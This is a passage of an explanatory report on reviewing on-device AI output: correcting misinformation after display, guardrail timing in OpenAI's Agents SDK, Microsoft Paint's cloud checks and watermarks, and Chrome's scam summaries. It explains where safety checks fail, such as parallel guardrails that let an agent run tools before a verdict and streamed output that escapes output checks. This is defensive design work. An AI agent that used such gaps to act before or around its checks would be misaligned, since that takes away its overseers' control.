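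In a second experiment, a specific rebuttal after the article reduced its influence. The influence disappeared entirely only when people were also given an explanation beforehand of why AI text can mislead. That explanation alone lowered people's trust in AI text in general but did not significantly reduce the article's effect.

These results weaken the case for just labelling offline answers as unchecked. Such a label is accurate and takes almost no effort to add, but people would probably rely on the answers anyway. It might still help by preparing users for a specific correction later.

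Correcting people's beliefs may also leave their behaviour unchanged. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three cases: feedback about an AI's errors doesn't change people's stated beliefs, it changes their beliefs too little, or it changes their stated beliefs but they keep relying on the AI. A provider that only asked users whether they had understood a correction would miss the third case. It would do better to check whether they stopped following the original advice.

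Repeated corrections could also help people learn how much to rely on the on-device model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people adjusted their reliance to the model's actual reliability when they learned which answers were correct. Without timely feedback, they may keep relying on a model that is consistently wrong. A server's corrections could provide some of that feedback, as long as the server is right.

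### Which harms a correction can undo

A correction can partly fix a false belief, and the experiments give good reason to expect a clear improvement if the user sees the correction before the belief matters. For example, someone who wrongly thinks spinach is full of iron loses little by learning the truth a day later.

Corrections can also relieve some distress, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) mentions fake images that led the families of passengers on a missing Malaysia Airlines flight to believe the plane had been found. A correction could end that false hope, but it couldn't spare them the shock of losing it. If a local model tells a user that a mole is certainly cancer, a correction a minute later should relieve most of the fear, though the user will have been badly frightened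 in the meantime and may keep worrying.

Studies of feelings that persist after a correction mostly measure attitudes to someone or something else, and their results conflict. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation equally, but negative misinformation had affected attitudes more to begin with, so part of its effect remained. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks failed to reverse the emotional damage that fake videos did to politicians' reputations. But *Did he or didn't he?* found that withdrawn accusations against a person had a small lasting effect in one experiment and none in two others. A cruel reply may contain no false claim to correct, in which case the app could only apologise and offer help.

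None of these experiments tested dangerous know-how. Spearing and colleagues chose economics partly to avoid misinformation that could directly harm their participants, and researchers would have even more reason not to hand out working instructions for a poison. A correction works by giving people a reason to stop believing something. There is no such reason when instructions are accurate, and the person who asked for them already knows they are dangerous. If people keep using information that they know is wrong, there is no reason to expect them to stop using information that is right. Deleting the text helps only with the parts that the user hasn't yet memorised or copied.

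A correction also can't undo what the user has already done, but it may limit the consequences. Someone who has mixed the chemicals can leave the room, and someone who has typed a password into a fraudulent form can change the password. If the bad advice was to take too much of a medicine every day, a correction after the first dose can prevent the rest. In these cases, the message needs to arrive quickly and say what to do now, and whether the user remembers it next week matters much less.

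Providers could use this distinction to choose when to block. Asynchronous review is defensible if the likely mistake is giving the user a false belief that someone could later correct. If the likely mistake is giving working instructions for a weapon, or advice that people carry out within seconds, the provider should withhold the answer until the check is finished.

### What a useful correction contains

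Wahlheim and colleagues compared three ways of correcting false headlines: labelling the false detail as false, labelling the true detail as true, and giving the false detail followed by the true one. Each participant saw all three formats, on different headlines. Immediately afterwards, both formats that repeated the false detail reduced belief more than the true detail alone. Participants returned after a week in one experiment and a month in another. By then belief had risen again after all three kinds of correction, but it was lowest for headlines corrected with both details. The advantage over the next-best format was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

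Remembering the correction made a large difference to whether people believed a headline. In the month-long experiment, when people lost their initial certainty that a headline had been corrected, they believed it about as much as they had before the correction.

In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an explicit reminder of the original claim reduced its influence and helped people remember the retraction. This finding and the results from Wahlheim and colleagues count against some researchers' earlier worry that repeating a false claim would strengthen it. The explicit repairs in Cheng and colleagues' watch-and-cloud system must not quote the mistaken opener, so they leave out a useful reminder. A stock sentence that replaces a deleted answer without mentioning what was wrong with it also leaves this out.

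People also need something to replace the false claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites research showing that a bare retraction leaves a gap in a person's explanation of events, and that a coherent alternative can fill it. This fits with Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis, in which appeals to coherence had a correlation of .55, well above the average for corrections. For a cleaning question, the correction would name a safe cleaner and explain why the mixture should be avoided.

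Other choices seem to matter less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* compared corrections that began with the myth, began with the fact or gave only the fact, and found that the format made a limited difference. *You don't have to tell a story!* found no support for the idea that corrections work better as narratives. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrections worked equally well whether they attributed the misinformation to deception or an honest error, so the app probably doesn't need to explain why the model made the mistake.

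Because the order has little effect on belief, the designer can put the most urgent part first. A correction of the cleaning advice might read: "Don't mix bleach and vinegar. If you already have, leave the room and get fresh air. The earlier answer said the mixture was safe, but it gives off poisonous chlorine gas. Use washing-up liquid and water instead." At four words a second, this takes about nine seconds to read, but the user reads the first two sentences, which protect them, in four.

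The designer also has to decide who should deliver the correction. Sen and Lee found that participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 with the web page. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. These results suggest that the correction should appear in the assistant's own conversation instead of a separate alert.

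But a user whose local model is often wrong should trust it less. Some of Sen and Lee's participants took the self-correction as a sign that Drew learned from its mistakes, whereas the server's review may not change a local model until its next update. The assistant should therefore say that a separate check found the error.

A correction could also cite an outside authority. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, people endorsed corrections of health misinformation slightly more when they came from a government health authority than from a chatbot. They also slightly preferred corrections that acknowledged the opposing view before refuting it. A correction about bleach and vinegar might therefore add that both are useful cleaners on their own.

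This advice applies only to false claims. If the local model has given accurate instructions for making a poison, a correction that repeated them would give the user a second copy. The app should remove the instructions and tell the user only that it removed them.

When the reviewer is wrong, a persuasive correction does more damage than an unpersuasive one. Costello and colleagues found that, without a rule requiring accuracy, GPT-4o moved people towards a conspiracy theory about as far as it moved others away from one, so users probably can't be relied on to spot a false correction. The reviewer in the earlier example was wrong eleven times for each time it was right, so if it explained every objection confidently, it could persuade far more people to abandon good answers than bad ones. The reviewer should correct confidently only when it is nearly certain, and otherwise say that it is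 unsure and give the user a source to check.

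## Checks that run while an agent is already acting

An *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, can send a message, change a setting or pay someone before the user has read anything. The model outputs the tool's name and inputs, and the program around it runs the tool, often within a fraction of a second.

A server-side reviewer can check text while the user reads it, and if it finds a problem late, the part the user hasn't read can still be removed. But when an agent sends a payment instruction, the bank receives all of it at once, so the reviewer has no reading time to use.

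OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, is a good case because its developers and users have publicly argued about this problem. OpenAI calls the SDK's automatic checks guardrails, and by default the ones that check the user's request run while the agent is already working. In the SDK's guides, a fast, cheap model checks requests for a slower, more expensive one. But in the phone design, the fast model acts while a slower one checks over a network, so the agent is even more likely to finish before the check does.

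### How developers got a choice

In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* (29 March 2025), rach proposed that an agent wait for its input guardrails to finish before taking its first step. In rach's example, an agent had access to a file system and a guardrail against deleting files. The guardrail and the agent's first step started together, so the agent could delete a file before the guardrail finished.

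An OpenAI maintainer closed the proposal three days later, saying that the behaviour was intended and documented, and that developers could run their own check before starting the agent. When rach asked why, the answer was that it reduces latency, because the agent has already made progress by the time a request passes. This makes sense when almost all requests are harmless and the program can discard the early progress, as it can with a partial answer but not with a deletion.

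rach could work around the problem after learning about it, but other developers still expected a guardrail to stop everything. In July 2025, adeelmc, in *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, reported that tools ran even after a guardrail had objected and the program had raised an error. This is worse than the problem rach described, in which the agent acts before the guardrail has decided. The report relies on one user's logs and includes no code to reproduce the fault, so it says little about how often this happened. It is plausible, though, because stopping one part of a program doesn't necessarily stop work already under way in another.

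OpenAI has since added a setting that lets developers choose whether a check runs alongside the model or finishes before the model starts. According to *Guardrails*, OpenAI's guide for JavaScript developers, runInParallel is still true by default, and setting it to false makes the check finish first. The Python version of *Guardrails* warns that when the two run in parallel, the agent "may have already consumed tokens and executed tools before being cancelled".

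OpenAI's other package of safety checks, described earlier, holds text back unless the developer turns on streaming. OpenAI is therefore more cautious by default about displaying text in one product than about running tools in the other, although a tool can do more damage.

### OpenAI's rule for choosing

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than "avoiding speculative work", meaning work the program may have to discard.

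When this rule is applied on a phone, wasted computation matters little, because a few unneeded words from a local model use only a bit of battery. The risk depends almost entirely on which tools the assistant can use. Starting early is low-risk if it can only write, and much riskier if it can spend the user's money.

The rule's main weakness is that it applies to the agent as a whole. Most tasks mix harmless steps with risky ones, and a developer who blocks the whole agent delays both. It would be better to let the agent start, then stop it just before any risky step.

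### Drafting, sending and paying

Suppose a woman gets a text from an unknown number: "Hi Mum, new phone. Can you send £400 for rent?" She tells her phone assistant to say yes and pay. The phone immediately uploads her request and the text, and the server's verdict takes effect 1.5 seconds later. Meanwhile, the local model writes a 12-word reply in 0.8 seconds. Assume sending the reply takes another 0.2 seconds and paying takes 0.3.

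| Arrangement | Draft finished | Message sent | Payment made | If the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel check | 0.8 s | 1.0 s | 1.3 s | both actions are complete |
| Blocking check | 2.3 s | 2.5 s | 2.8 s | the agent never starts |
| Draft at once, hold the actions | 0.8 s | 1.7 s | 2.0 s | she has a draft, but nothing has been sent or paid |

With the parallel check, the money leaves 0.2 seconds before the verdict. Holding only the actions prevents this but delays the payment by 0.7 seconds. This is still 0.8 seconds faster than blocking the whole agent, because the model writes the draft during the wait. If the reply had 23 words or more, the verdict would arrive before the model finished writing, and holding the actions would add no delay.

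Checking the request is enough to catch this scam, because the evidence is in the text that the phone uploaded. It wouldn't catch a mistake by the local model. If the woman asks the assistant to send Sam the £40 she owes him and the model enters £400, the request is fine, so the check should pass it in either mode. To catch the error, the reviewer has to see the proposed payment.

Suppose the phone waits until the draft is finished, then uploads the message and the payment details together. The verdict arrives at 2.3 seconds, the message goes out at 2.5 seconds and the payment at 2.8. The blocking check in the table has the same timings, but here the user sees the draft much sooner and the reviewer has checked the real amount. This is a much better use of the wait when the local model is weak. Reviewing the two actions one after the other would delay the payment until 4.3 seconds, so the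 phone should group them when it can.

Grouping also prevents a smaller problem, where the reviewer passes the message but later stops the payment, leaving Sam with a text saying money is on its way when it isn't.

### Checking the tool instead of the request

The SDK has two ways to check an action just before it happens. The first is a *tool guardrail*, which a developer attaches to a particular tool. It can inspect a call before the tool runs, then allow the call, skip it or stop the agent. Another guardrail on the same tool can check the result, but only after the tool has acted. If the tool made a payment, for example, this guardrail could hide the receipt from the model but couldn't recover the money.

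Where a check is placed matters because input guardrails, which check the request, run only for the first agent in a chain. If that agent passes a task to a second agent that makes payments, the second agent's input guardrails never run. OpenAI therefore advises developers who need a check on every custom tool call to put it next to the tool that has the side effect.

Tool guardrails cover functions that the developer has written, but not the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands or editing files. A developer who relied on tool guardrails alone would therefore leave some of the riskiest actions unchecked.

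The SDK's other mechanism, *approval*, can cover at least some of these, because OpenAI recommends it for shell commands as well as for cancellations and edits. When a tool needs approval, the SDK records the proposed call instead of running it, and gives the app a saved copy of the agent's state. After the app approves or rejects the call, the agent continues from where it stopped. OpenAI says either a person or a policy can make this decision. On a phone, the server's verdict could serve as the policy, and the user would decide only the doubtful cases.

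A developer can require approval for every tool call or only for some. In OpenAI's Japanese guide to approvals, *人間の介入(HITL)*, cancelling an order always needs approval, while a function checks an email's subject line to determine whether sending it does. This saves time on routine emails, but a subject line is poor evidence of what an email contains. An email with the subject "Re: dinner" could contain the user's bank password, so a phone assistant would need to check the body and recipient too.

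A rejection can also help the model correct its call. The JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human in the loop* explains that the app can attach a message to a rejected call. The reviewer could report that the user asked for £40 but the payment was for £400, and the local model could then propose the right amount. The app would have to send the new proposal for review too.

The same guide notes that a single approval can cover several computer actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking. An app that asks the user to approve such a batch should describe what the click will do, since "move and click" could mean closing a window or making a purchase. The Python version of OpenAI's *Human in the loop* describes an "always approve" option that the SDK saves with the paused task. This option is convenient for reading a calendar but a bad idea for payments, because one hasty tap would also approve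 later payments in the same task.

Developers should also be careful when copying OpenAI's sample code. One example prints a message that an order cancellation needs approval, then approves it without asking anyone. This is presumably a placeholder, but an app that kept it would pause for approval without anyone reviewing the cancellation. In the JavaScript guide to guardrails, a check meant to block requests for help with maths homework has its condition reversed, so it would block everything except those requests.

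### Letting the text through

Approvals work with streaming, so the user can read the agent's text as the model produces it, while a tool call waits for approval. In an example in OpenAI's *Streaming*, the text appears immediately, the program asks the user about each pending call, and the agent then continues. *Streaming and flow control*, from the documentation for the competing platform Akka, also describes holding a tool call that an agent makes while its text is streaming.

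This seems the best general arrangement for a phone assistant. Most text can be reviewed asynchronously and corrected if necessary, while actions wait for a verdict. The app needs to label a waiting action clearly. If the model has written "I'll pay Sam now" and the screen shows nothing else, the user may assume the payment has gone through and put the phone away.

The SDK's *output guardrails*, which check the agent's final answer, are much less useful here because they run after the agent has finished using its tools. They can also make a mistake worse. Suppose the agent mistakenly pays Sam, writes "I've sent Sam £400", and the guardrail rejects the answer. If the app shows only an error message, the user won't learn that the money was sent. She may think the payment failed and try again, so the app should always report completed actions, even when it withholds the answer.

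With streaming, an output guardrail can't reliably hold back the text either. The Python version of *Streaming* describes events that pass straight from the model to the app, which can display them immediately. The guardrail starts only after the agent has finished, when the user may have already read most of the answer. As with Azure's late annotations, an app that stops listening for events after the last visible word could plausibly miss a failed check.

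Theory Delta's *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* (2026) goes further and claims that guardrails no longer block anything once streaming is on. This claim, based on reading the source code without a test run, is fair for output guardrails and parallel checks on the request, but seems too strong for other checks. A blocking check on the request finishes before the agent produces any text, and a required approval still stops a tool call in a streamed task. A developer can also hold back the streamed text until it passes the output guardrail.

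### Which actions can go ahead

How long an action can wait and whether the app can reverse it matter more than which tool performs it. A phone assistant could sort common actions like this:

| What the app does | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the action without the user noticing | sending an email, uploading a photo to a shared album | nobody is waiting for it to happen this second |
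| Acts at once and reverses it if necessary | changing the brightness, adding a calendar entry, moving a photo to the bin | the user expects an instant response, and the old state is easy to restore |
| Waits visibly for a verdict | paying, deleting permanently, unlocking the front door | the user notices the delay, but a mistake is hard or impossible to reverse |

Many irreversible actions belong in the first row. For example, a sender can't take back an email once the recipient has read it, but hardly anyone minds if it goes out two seconds late. If the reviewer takes 1.5 seconds, users should notice few waits, and those should be short.

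Which row a tool call belongs in also depends on its details. Muting a phone is easy to reverse, but the user may miss a call from a hospital in the meantime. Adding a calendar entry is harmless unless it sends invitations to forty colleagues. A fixed list of tools is a reasonable start, but the app also needs rules about recipients, amounts and timing.

### Undo periods and compensating actions

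An *undo period* is a short delay in which the user can cancel an action that the app appears to have carried out. Email programs often offer one after the user presses "send". The program waits a few seconds before sending the message, so it doesn't have to retrieve it from the recipient if the user cancels.

The same delay leaves time for a review. If the draft is ready at 0.8 seconds and the undo period lasts five seconds, the message leaves at 5.8 seconds. A review that takes 1.5 seconds finishes at 2.3, with 3.5 seconds to spare. This is blocking review, but the user has moved on to something else and probably won't notice the wait. The screen should show "sending" instead of "sent", since the message is still on the phone.

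A *compensating action* is meant to offset an earlier one, like a refund after a payment or an apology after a rude message. It works well for settings if the app saved the old value first. It is less reliable when someone else has to cooperate. A shop will usually refund a mistaken order, but the scammer who sent the "Hi Mum" text won't return the £400.

A reversible action can still have consequences that can't be undone. If the local model turns off a seven o'clock alarm the night before, the app can turn it back on at any time until seven. The app can still restore the setting at half past seven, but by then the user has overslept. The reviewer therefore has to finish before the action starts to have consequences, which may be hours later or almost immediately.

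False alarms are another reason to prefer holding an action to reversing it. If the app automatically reversed every payment that the reviewer in the earlier example objected to, it would cancel eleven good payments for each bad one, and some of the good ones might be rent. If it held the payments and asked the users instead, eleven people would have to answer an unnecessary question. But the question has to explain the objection. The woman who got the "Hi Mum" text already wants to pay, so "Are you sure?" will probably get a yes, while a suggestion to ring her child's old number might stop her.

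### When no verdict arrives

An app that holds actions for approval has to decide what to do if the reviewer never answers. Temporal's *Human in the loop Python*, a guide to building agents on software for long-running tasks, describes an agent that carries out safe actions immediately and holds risky ones for approval. The agent cancels a risky action if the reviewer rejects it or doesn't answer in time. The wait can last hours or days, which suits a large purchase better than a text saying the user is running late.

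OpenAI also recommends failing closed for agents that do authorised cybersecurity work. It advises giving a separate reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to judge it, and refusing the action if the review times out. Both practices would suit payments on a phone. The reviewer needs the payee, the amount and the user's instruction, and in the scam example it would also need the text that asked for money. It seldom needs the rest of the conversation, so checking an action may reveal less than checking every answer.

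Failing closed is less disruptive for actions than for text, because a phone that can't reach the reviewer usually can't send an email or make a bank transfer either. The difficult cases are an outage at the reviewer while the rest of the internet works, and actions that happen entirely on the phone. An outage shouldn't stop the user from paying by hand in the banking app. For actions on the phone, the app can usually choose a reversible version, such as moving photos to the bin and emptying it only after the review.

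## Images made on the PC and checked in the cloud: Microsoft Paint

Cocreator, a feature of the Paint program in Windows, makes images on the user's own PC but depends on a server for safety checks. The user types a prompt, such as "a cat in a garden", and starts to sketch, and Cocreator uses both to make a more finished picture beside the canvas. Microsoft has already shipped it, so it shows the practical drawbacks for users of uploading prompts for review. The available evidence suggests that the server checks the prompt before the PC draws anything, which is blocking review.

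Cocreator requires a Copilot+ PC, which is a Windows computer with a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed to run AI models. Microsoft doesn't limit how many images people can make with Cocreator, but they must sign in with a Microsoft account and be online. In what Microsoft calls a "hybrid approach", the NPU makes the image and the company's Azure cloud service runs the safety systems.

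### What leaves the PC

Microsoft says it collects device and user identifiers along with the prompts, to prevent and monitor abuse. It also says it doesn't store the user's input images or the generated images. This doesn't show whether Paint ever sends them to a server, since a server can use an image and then delete it.

In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, Xusheng Li (2026) reverse-engineered a version of Paint and found that, to generate an image, it sends the prompt to a Microsoft server, which returns a moderated prompt and an identifier. *Microsoft Paint e Foto inseriscono un identificatore invisibile nelle immagini AI*, an Italian report on Li's work from ilsoftware.it, adds that the request includes the chosen style and the identifier of any previous request.

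The finished picture may leave the PC too. Paint attaches Content Credentials, a signed record in the file that identifies the picture as AI-generated. According to *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud* (2026), a blog post that draws on Li's work, when the user saves the image, Paint uploads it to get this signature. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* also describes the upload, but both accounts appear to rely on the same research.

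| Data | What Microsoft says | What outside accounts add |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | collects it, with device and user identifiers | Paint sends it before generating, with the style and any previous request's identifier |
| User's drawing | doesn't store it | they don't list it among the contents of that request |
| Generated image | doesn't store it | Paint uploads it for signing when the user saves it |

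If the upload works as described, it is the closest Paint comes to asynchronous review. A server that also checked the picture for harmful content could refuse to sign it, but only after the user had seen it. The outside accounts mention only signing at this stage.

### Before or after the picture appears

Microsoft's support page doesn't make clear whether the check comes before or after the picture appears. The company says the filtering is meant "to prevent the generation" of harmful content, which suggests an early check, but companies also use such phrases loosely.

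According to Li's analysis, the local model starts only after the server has returned the moderated prompt. Once the NPU has made the image, Paint runs further safety checks on it and adds an invisible watermark before returning it. If the watermark fails, Paint reports an error and doesn't show the image. CyberInsider also describes the prompt check as coming before generation. Microsoft could change this order in an update, but on this evidence Cocreator doesn't use asynchronous review.

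Unlike a check after the image is generated, a check beforehand lets the server return a revised prompt, so the local model never works from the original wording. For example, the server could remove a celebrity's name and let the rest of the request through. Its reply also records whether the prompt refers to a person, presumably so that Paint can treat such requests more carefully.

Checking the prompt isn't enough, because someone could type "two people at the beach" and sketch something obscene. The later checks on the image may catch this, but it isn't clear whether they run on the PC or on a server. This matters a great deal for privacy, because a check on the PC wouldn't require an upload.

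Microsoft also doesn't describe what Cocreator does when the connection drops or Azure is down. It probably fails closed and withholds the image, since Paint needs the server's identifier for the watermark and treats a failed watermark as an error. That would be only a minor inconvenience in a drawing program.

### What a flag does to an account

Microsoft warns that abuse, such as repeated attempts to create harmful content, may lead to automatic suspension from Cocreator or generative fill, a related tool that adds objects to a picture. In severe cases the suspension can be permanent. Unlike a retraction, a suspension limits the account's future use of these tools without affecting pictures the user has already made.

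The same penalty would work for a local assistant with asynchronous review. If the assistant gave someone instructions for a weapon and the review flagged them an hour later, the provider couldn't take the instructions back, but it could disable the assistant for that account. This gives people a reason not to try and limits how often they can succeed. It does little against someone who needs only one answer or can easily open another account.

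A penalty also makes sense only when the user is at fault. Suppose someone asks an innocent question and the local model dangerously tells them to mix bleach and vinegar. The user may be the victim, so the flag should go to the model's developers and not count against the user's account. The reviewer should judge the request and the response separately, because a single "harmful" label on the whole exchange doesn't show which of them was the problem.

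False alarms also add up. The reviewer in the earlier example flagged 1% of harmless exchanges and 90% of harmful ones. If a provider suspended anyone with three flags, and false alarms were independent, a person who entered 100 harmless prompts would have about an 8% chance of suspension, and 88% after 500 prompts. Someone who entered only harmful prompts would have a 95% chance of suspension within four attempts.

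A simple count of flags therefore catches determined misusers quickly, but it eventually suspends most honest heavy users too. This is a realistic concern because Cocreator allows unlimited images. The share of a person's recent prompts that the reviewer flagged would be a fairer measure, though false alarms probably affect some users more than others. A horror illustrator might have far more than 1% of prompts wrongly flagged because of their subject matter.

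Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts lead to suspension, how long a temporary suspension lasts, or how to appeal. It is also unclear whether a permanent suspension covers only these features or the whole Microsoft account. This matters because many people keep their email and files under the same account. Since an automated reviewer makes mistakes, losing one drawing feature seems a more proportionate penalty, and a person should check anything harsher.

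### What users give up

Cocreator doesn't work offline or anonymously, though people may reasonably expect both from a program that generates images locally. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's new Paint Cocreator requires an NPU* shows how easily the word "locally" misleads people. Its writer first concluded that users didn't need an internet connection, then reported that Microsoft requires one. He also worried that someone could steal the stored prompts and use them against users.

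Paint's second feature, Image Creator, makes pictures on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* uses the same wording about identifiers and prompts as for Cocreator. Moving the model onto the PC therefore doesn't make users' prompts any more private. It does give them unlimited images, whereas Image Creator requires credits, and it may keep their sketches on the PC.

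Each new request can also include the identifier of the previous one, so Microsoft's server can link a series of prompts. This could help a reviewer notice someone who splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps, but it also creates a record of what an ordinary user was trying to draw.

Paint also hides a separate 16-byte identifier in the picture's pixels, repeating every bit at least three times across the image. If Microsoft keeps a record of which account received which identifier, it could trace a picture found online back to the person who made it. It could then flag the image months after it was made, for instance if someone used it to harass a classmate. Office Watch calls the identifier "user traceable", but no outsider has shown that Microsoft keeps such a record. *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud* notes that Li studied the exchange between Paint and the server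 and never claimed to have seen Microsoft's databases.

Clubic's *À quoi sert le code caché que Paint glisse dans chaque image* explains that the EU's AI Act requires only a machine-readable sign that an image is artificial, so a generic mark would be enough. A voluntary EU code of practice from June 2026 advises against putting privacy-sensitive information in the data that records an image's origin.

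Some users object more to the secrecy of the check than to the check itself. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* was happy for Microsoft to moderate prompts but wished it were more open about doing so. A phone assistant could meet that objection fairly easily by showing next to the text box what it uploads and how long the provider keeps it.

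### Whether European law would treat the upload as necessary

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the source of cookie banners, generally requires companies to get consent before storing information on someone's device or accessing information already there. The main exception is access strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

The first dispute is whether the rule applies to a prompt. A provider could argue that the user typed it and pressed a button, so the company took nothing from the device. That argument is much harder to make about an answer that a local model wrote and the app uploaded in the background. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, defined access broadly in guidelines it finalised in 2024. If an app's code sends locally produced information to a server, the Board counts this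 as gaining access to that information.

The next dispute is over "strictly necessary". A provider could argue that the service the user requested includes a safety check, and that nobody could responsibly offer an image generator without one. Regulators have accepted a similar argument for some security features, such as cookies that detect repeated failed logins. The provider could add that new tricks for evading filters appear constantly, and that it can counter them sooner on a server than through an app update.

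One argument against calling the upload strictly necessary is that the model can produce its output without the server. European regulators wrote in 2012 that necessity depends on the user's point of view. A check that mainly protects other people, or the company's reputation, isn't obviously part of what the user requested. If a filter on the device would work nearly as well, the upload is only a convenience for the provider.

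Asynchronous review has a weaker claim to the exception than Paint's early check. Microsoft can argue that Paint's check is necessary because Paint won't make the picture until the prompt has passed. An assistant that has already displayed its answer has provided the service, so it is difficult to argue that a review ten seconds later was strictly necessary. The best reply is probably that the requested service includes corrections. That is plausible for a warning about bleach, which helps the person who asked, but much less so for a silent flag on their account.

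Asking for consent would avoid this argument, but people who plan to misuse the model could refuse. If refusing means losing the assistant, regulators may doubt that anyone's consent was freely given. How a court would rule is uncertain, but a provider whose assistant uploads every exchange would be safer asking for consent than relying on the exception.

The other law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under its principle of data minimisation, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. This applies even when the user has consented, and what counts as necessary depends on what the review is for:

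| Purpose | What the provider needs | What it can probably do without |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one exchange | the text and enough context to judge it | the user's identity, once the verdict has reached the device |
| Suspending repeat offenders | an account identifier and a record of violations | the text of exchanges that passed |
| Finding faults in the local model | examples of bad answers | the names of the people who received them |

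In the earlier example, the reviewer flagged 1,089 of 100,000 exchanges. If the provider deleted the others as soon as they passed, it would keep only about 1% of what users uploaded. It would struggle to find the 10 harmful exchanges that the reviewer missed, or to spot a request spread over several messages. Keeping a small sample with the names removed would help with the first problem, and keeping recent exchanges for a day or so might be enough for the second. Microsoft doesn't say on Cocreator's support page how long it keeps prompts.

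Data minimisation could also change how Paint signs pictures. Content Credentials link the signed record to the image through a hash, a short code calculated from the file. A server can sign a record containing the hash without receiving the picture. If Paint uploads the whole image just for a signature, Microsoft should explain why.

A reviewer with too little context makes more mistakes, so collecting less data isn't always fairer to the user. The word "adequate" in the GDPR gives a provider some room to send the user's question along with the answer. The provider can also reduce exposure by sending only a summary, as Chrome does for its scam warnings, or by using servers designed so that their operator can't read the data.

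### The text model built into Windows

Microsoft handles text differently with Phi Silica, a small language model that Windows provides for other companies' apps to answer questions, summarise documents or rewrite text. According to Microsoft's *Phi Silica Transparency Note*, no prompts or outputs go to Microsoft or anyone else while the model is working. The model launched on Copilot+ PCs and now also runs on some ordinary PCs with a suitable graphics card.

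Phi Silica still has safety filters. Microsoft's *Content moderation* explains that they are on by default and check both the prompt and the response for the same four kinds of harm as Azure's main filters. Developers can adjust how strict the filters are, but can't allow the most severe content. The filters presumably run on the PC, since the text stays there. Microsoft describes them as controlling what the model returns, so they appear to block harmful text before the app receives it.

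Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card* says that the model checks its output more often when it streams text to the screen, which adds "modest overhead". But the checks run locally and need no network round trip, so there is much less reason to show the text first and review it later.

Like Azure's filters, these would probably pass the bleach advice. A stronger reviewer on a server might recognise the mistake, but this design never sends it the answer. Microsoft tells developers to warn users about errors and give them a way to report bad output. Reporting is good for privacy because the user chooses what to send, but someone who believes the bleach advice has no reason to report it.

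Microsoft also describes "robust content moderation and abuse monitoring" as essential now that more people can use Phi Silica. But Microsoft doesn't receive the prompts, so it can't count one person's repeated attempts as it can in Paint. Each app's developer is responsible for that, and Microsoft advises developers not to log prompts or responses without informed consent. A person suspended from one app could use the same model through another.

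Microsoft explains Cocreator's cloud checks by pointing to the risks of AI-generated images. This is plausible, since a fake sexual picture of a real person can hurt someone who never used the PC. But Microsoft's *Get started with AI Image Generation* describes an image model for other developers that also runs on the PC, with adjustable filters for prompts and pictures, and doesn't mention signing in or being online. It doesn't say where those filters run, so they may also use a server. If they run only on the PC, the difference may have more to do with who is responsible for the app than with the danger of images, because Microsoft is responsible for Paint, while other developers are responsible for their own apps.

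Microsoft recommends that each app have a "kill switch" that can quickly turn Phi Silica off if the model itself is faulty. If many people reported the bleach advice, a developer could disable the feature for everyone without reading anyone else's conversations. But people who were using the model safely would lose it too, and the shutdown command wouldn't reach a PC that was offline.

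## Chrome's scam warnings: sending a summary instead of the content

Microsoft's Paint uploads the user's full prompt for its safety check, while Google's Chrome browser has a scam check that sends a summary of the page instead. When a web page does something suspicious, a small language model on the user's computer generates a short description of the page, which a server uses to help decide whether it is a scam. The page stays open during the check, so the timing matches asynchronous review.

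The main difference is that Chrome's local model describes a page someone else wrote, while a phone assistant would have to describe its own answer. Describing a bad answer is much harder if the model failed to detect that it was bad.

### From a suspicious page to a warning

Google announced the feature, which is meant to catch tech support scams, with Chrome 137 in May 2025. The scammers use web pages that falsely warn of a virus or another serious fault on the computer, then persuade the user to pay for useless help or give them remote access. In *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) explain that such pages may fill the screen and disable the keyboard and mouse to create a sense of crisis. When a page tries to lock the keyboard, Chrome therefore starts Gemini Nano, Google's on-device language model.

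Nano receives the page's text. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, defines the output as two short pieces of text, the page's brand and its intent. Petrovic (2025), in *What does Gemini think about your brand?*, approximately reconstructed an early version of the model's instructions from a file on his computer. The instructions were to name the brand, summarise the page's intent in one sentence, and "not leak PII data" (personally identifiable information). For a fake virus alert, the model might write "Microsoft" and "gets visitors to phone a support line about a virus".

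According to Bawa and colleagues, the final verdict comes from Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which combines the summary with other information about the site. Petrovic thought that another classifier on the device judged the page. If Safe Browsing classifies the page as probably a scam, Chrome covers it with a warning. Chromium's settings mention users who bypass such warnings, so a false alarm needn't keep them from a safe page.

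In Chromium's code, the report contains the page's address as well as the summary, and it can include a numerical description of the page's appearance and the chain of pages that led the user there. For signed-in users, Chrome adds a token linked to their account. The extra data probably helps Google detect scams a great deal, since a page presented as Microsoft's at an address Microsoft doesn't own is suspicious even if the summary is bland. But Google also learns which page the user visited, so the summary protects the page's text much better than it protects the user's browsing history.

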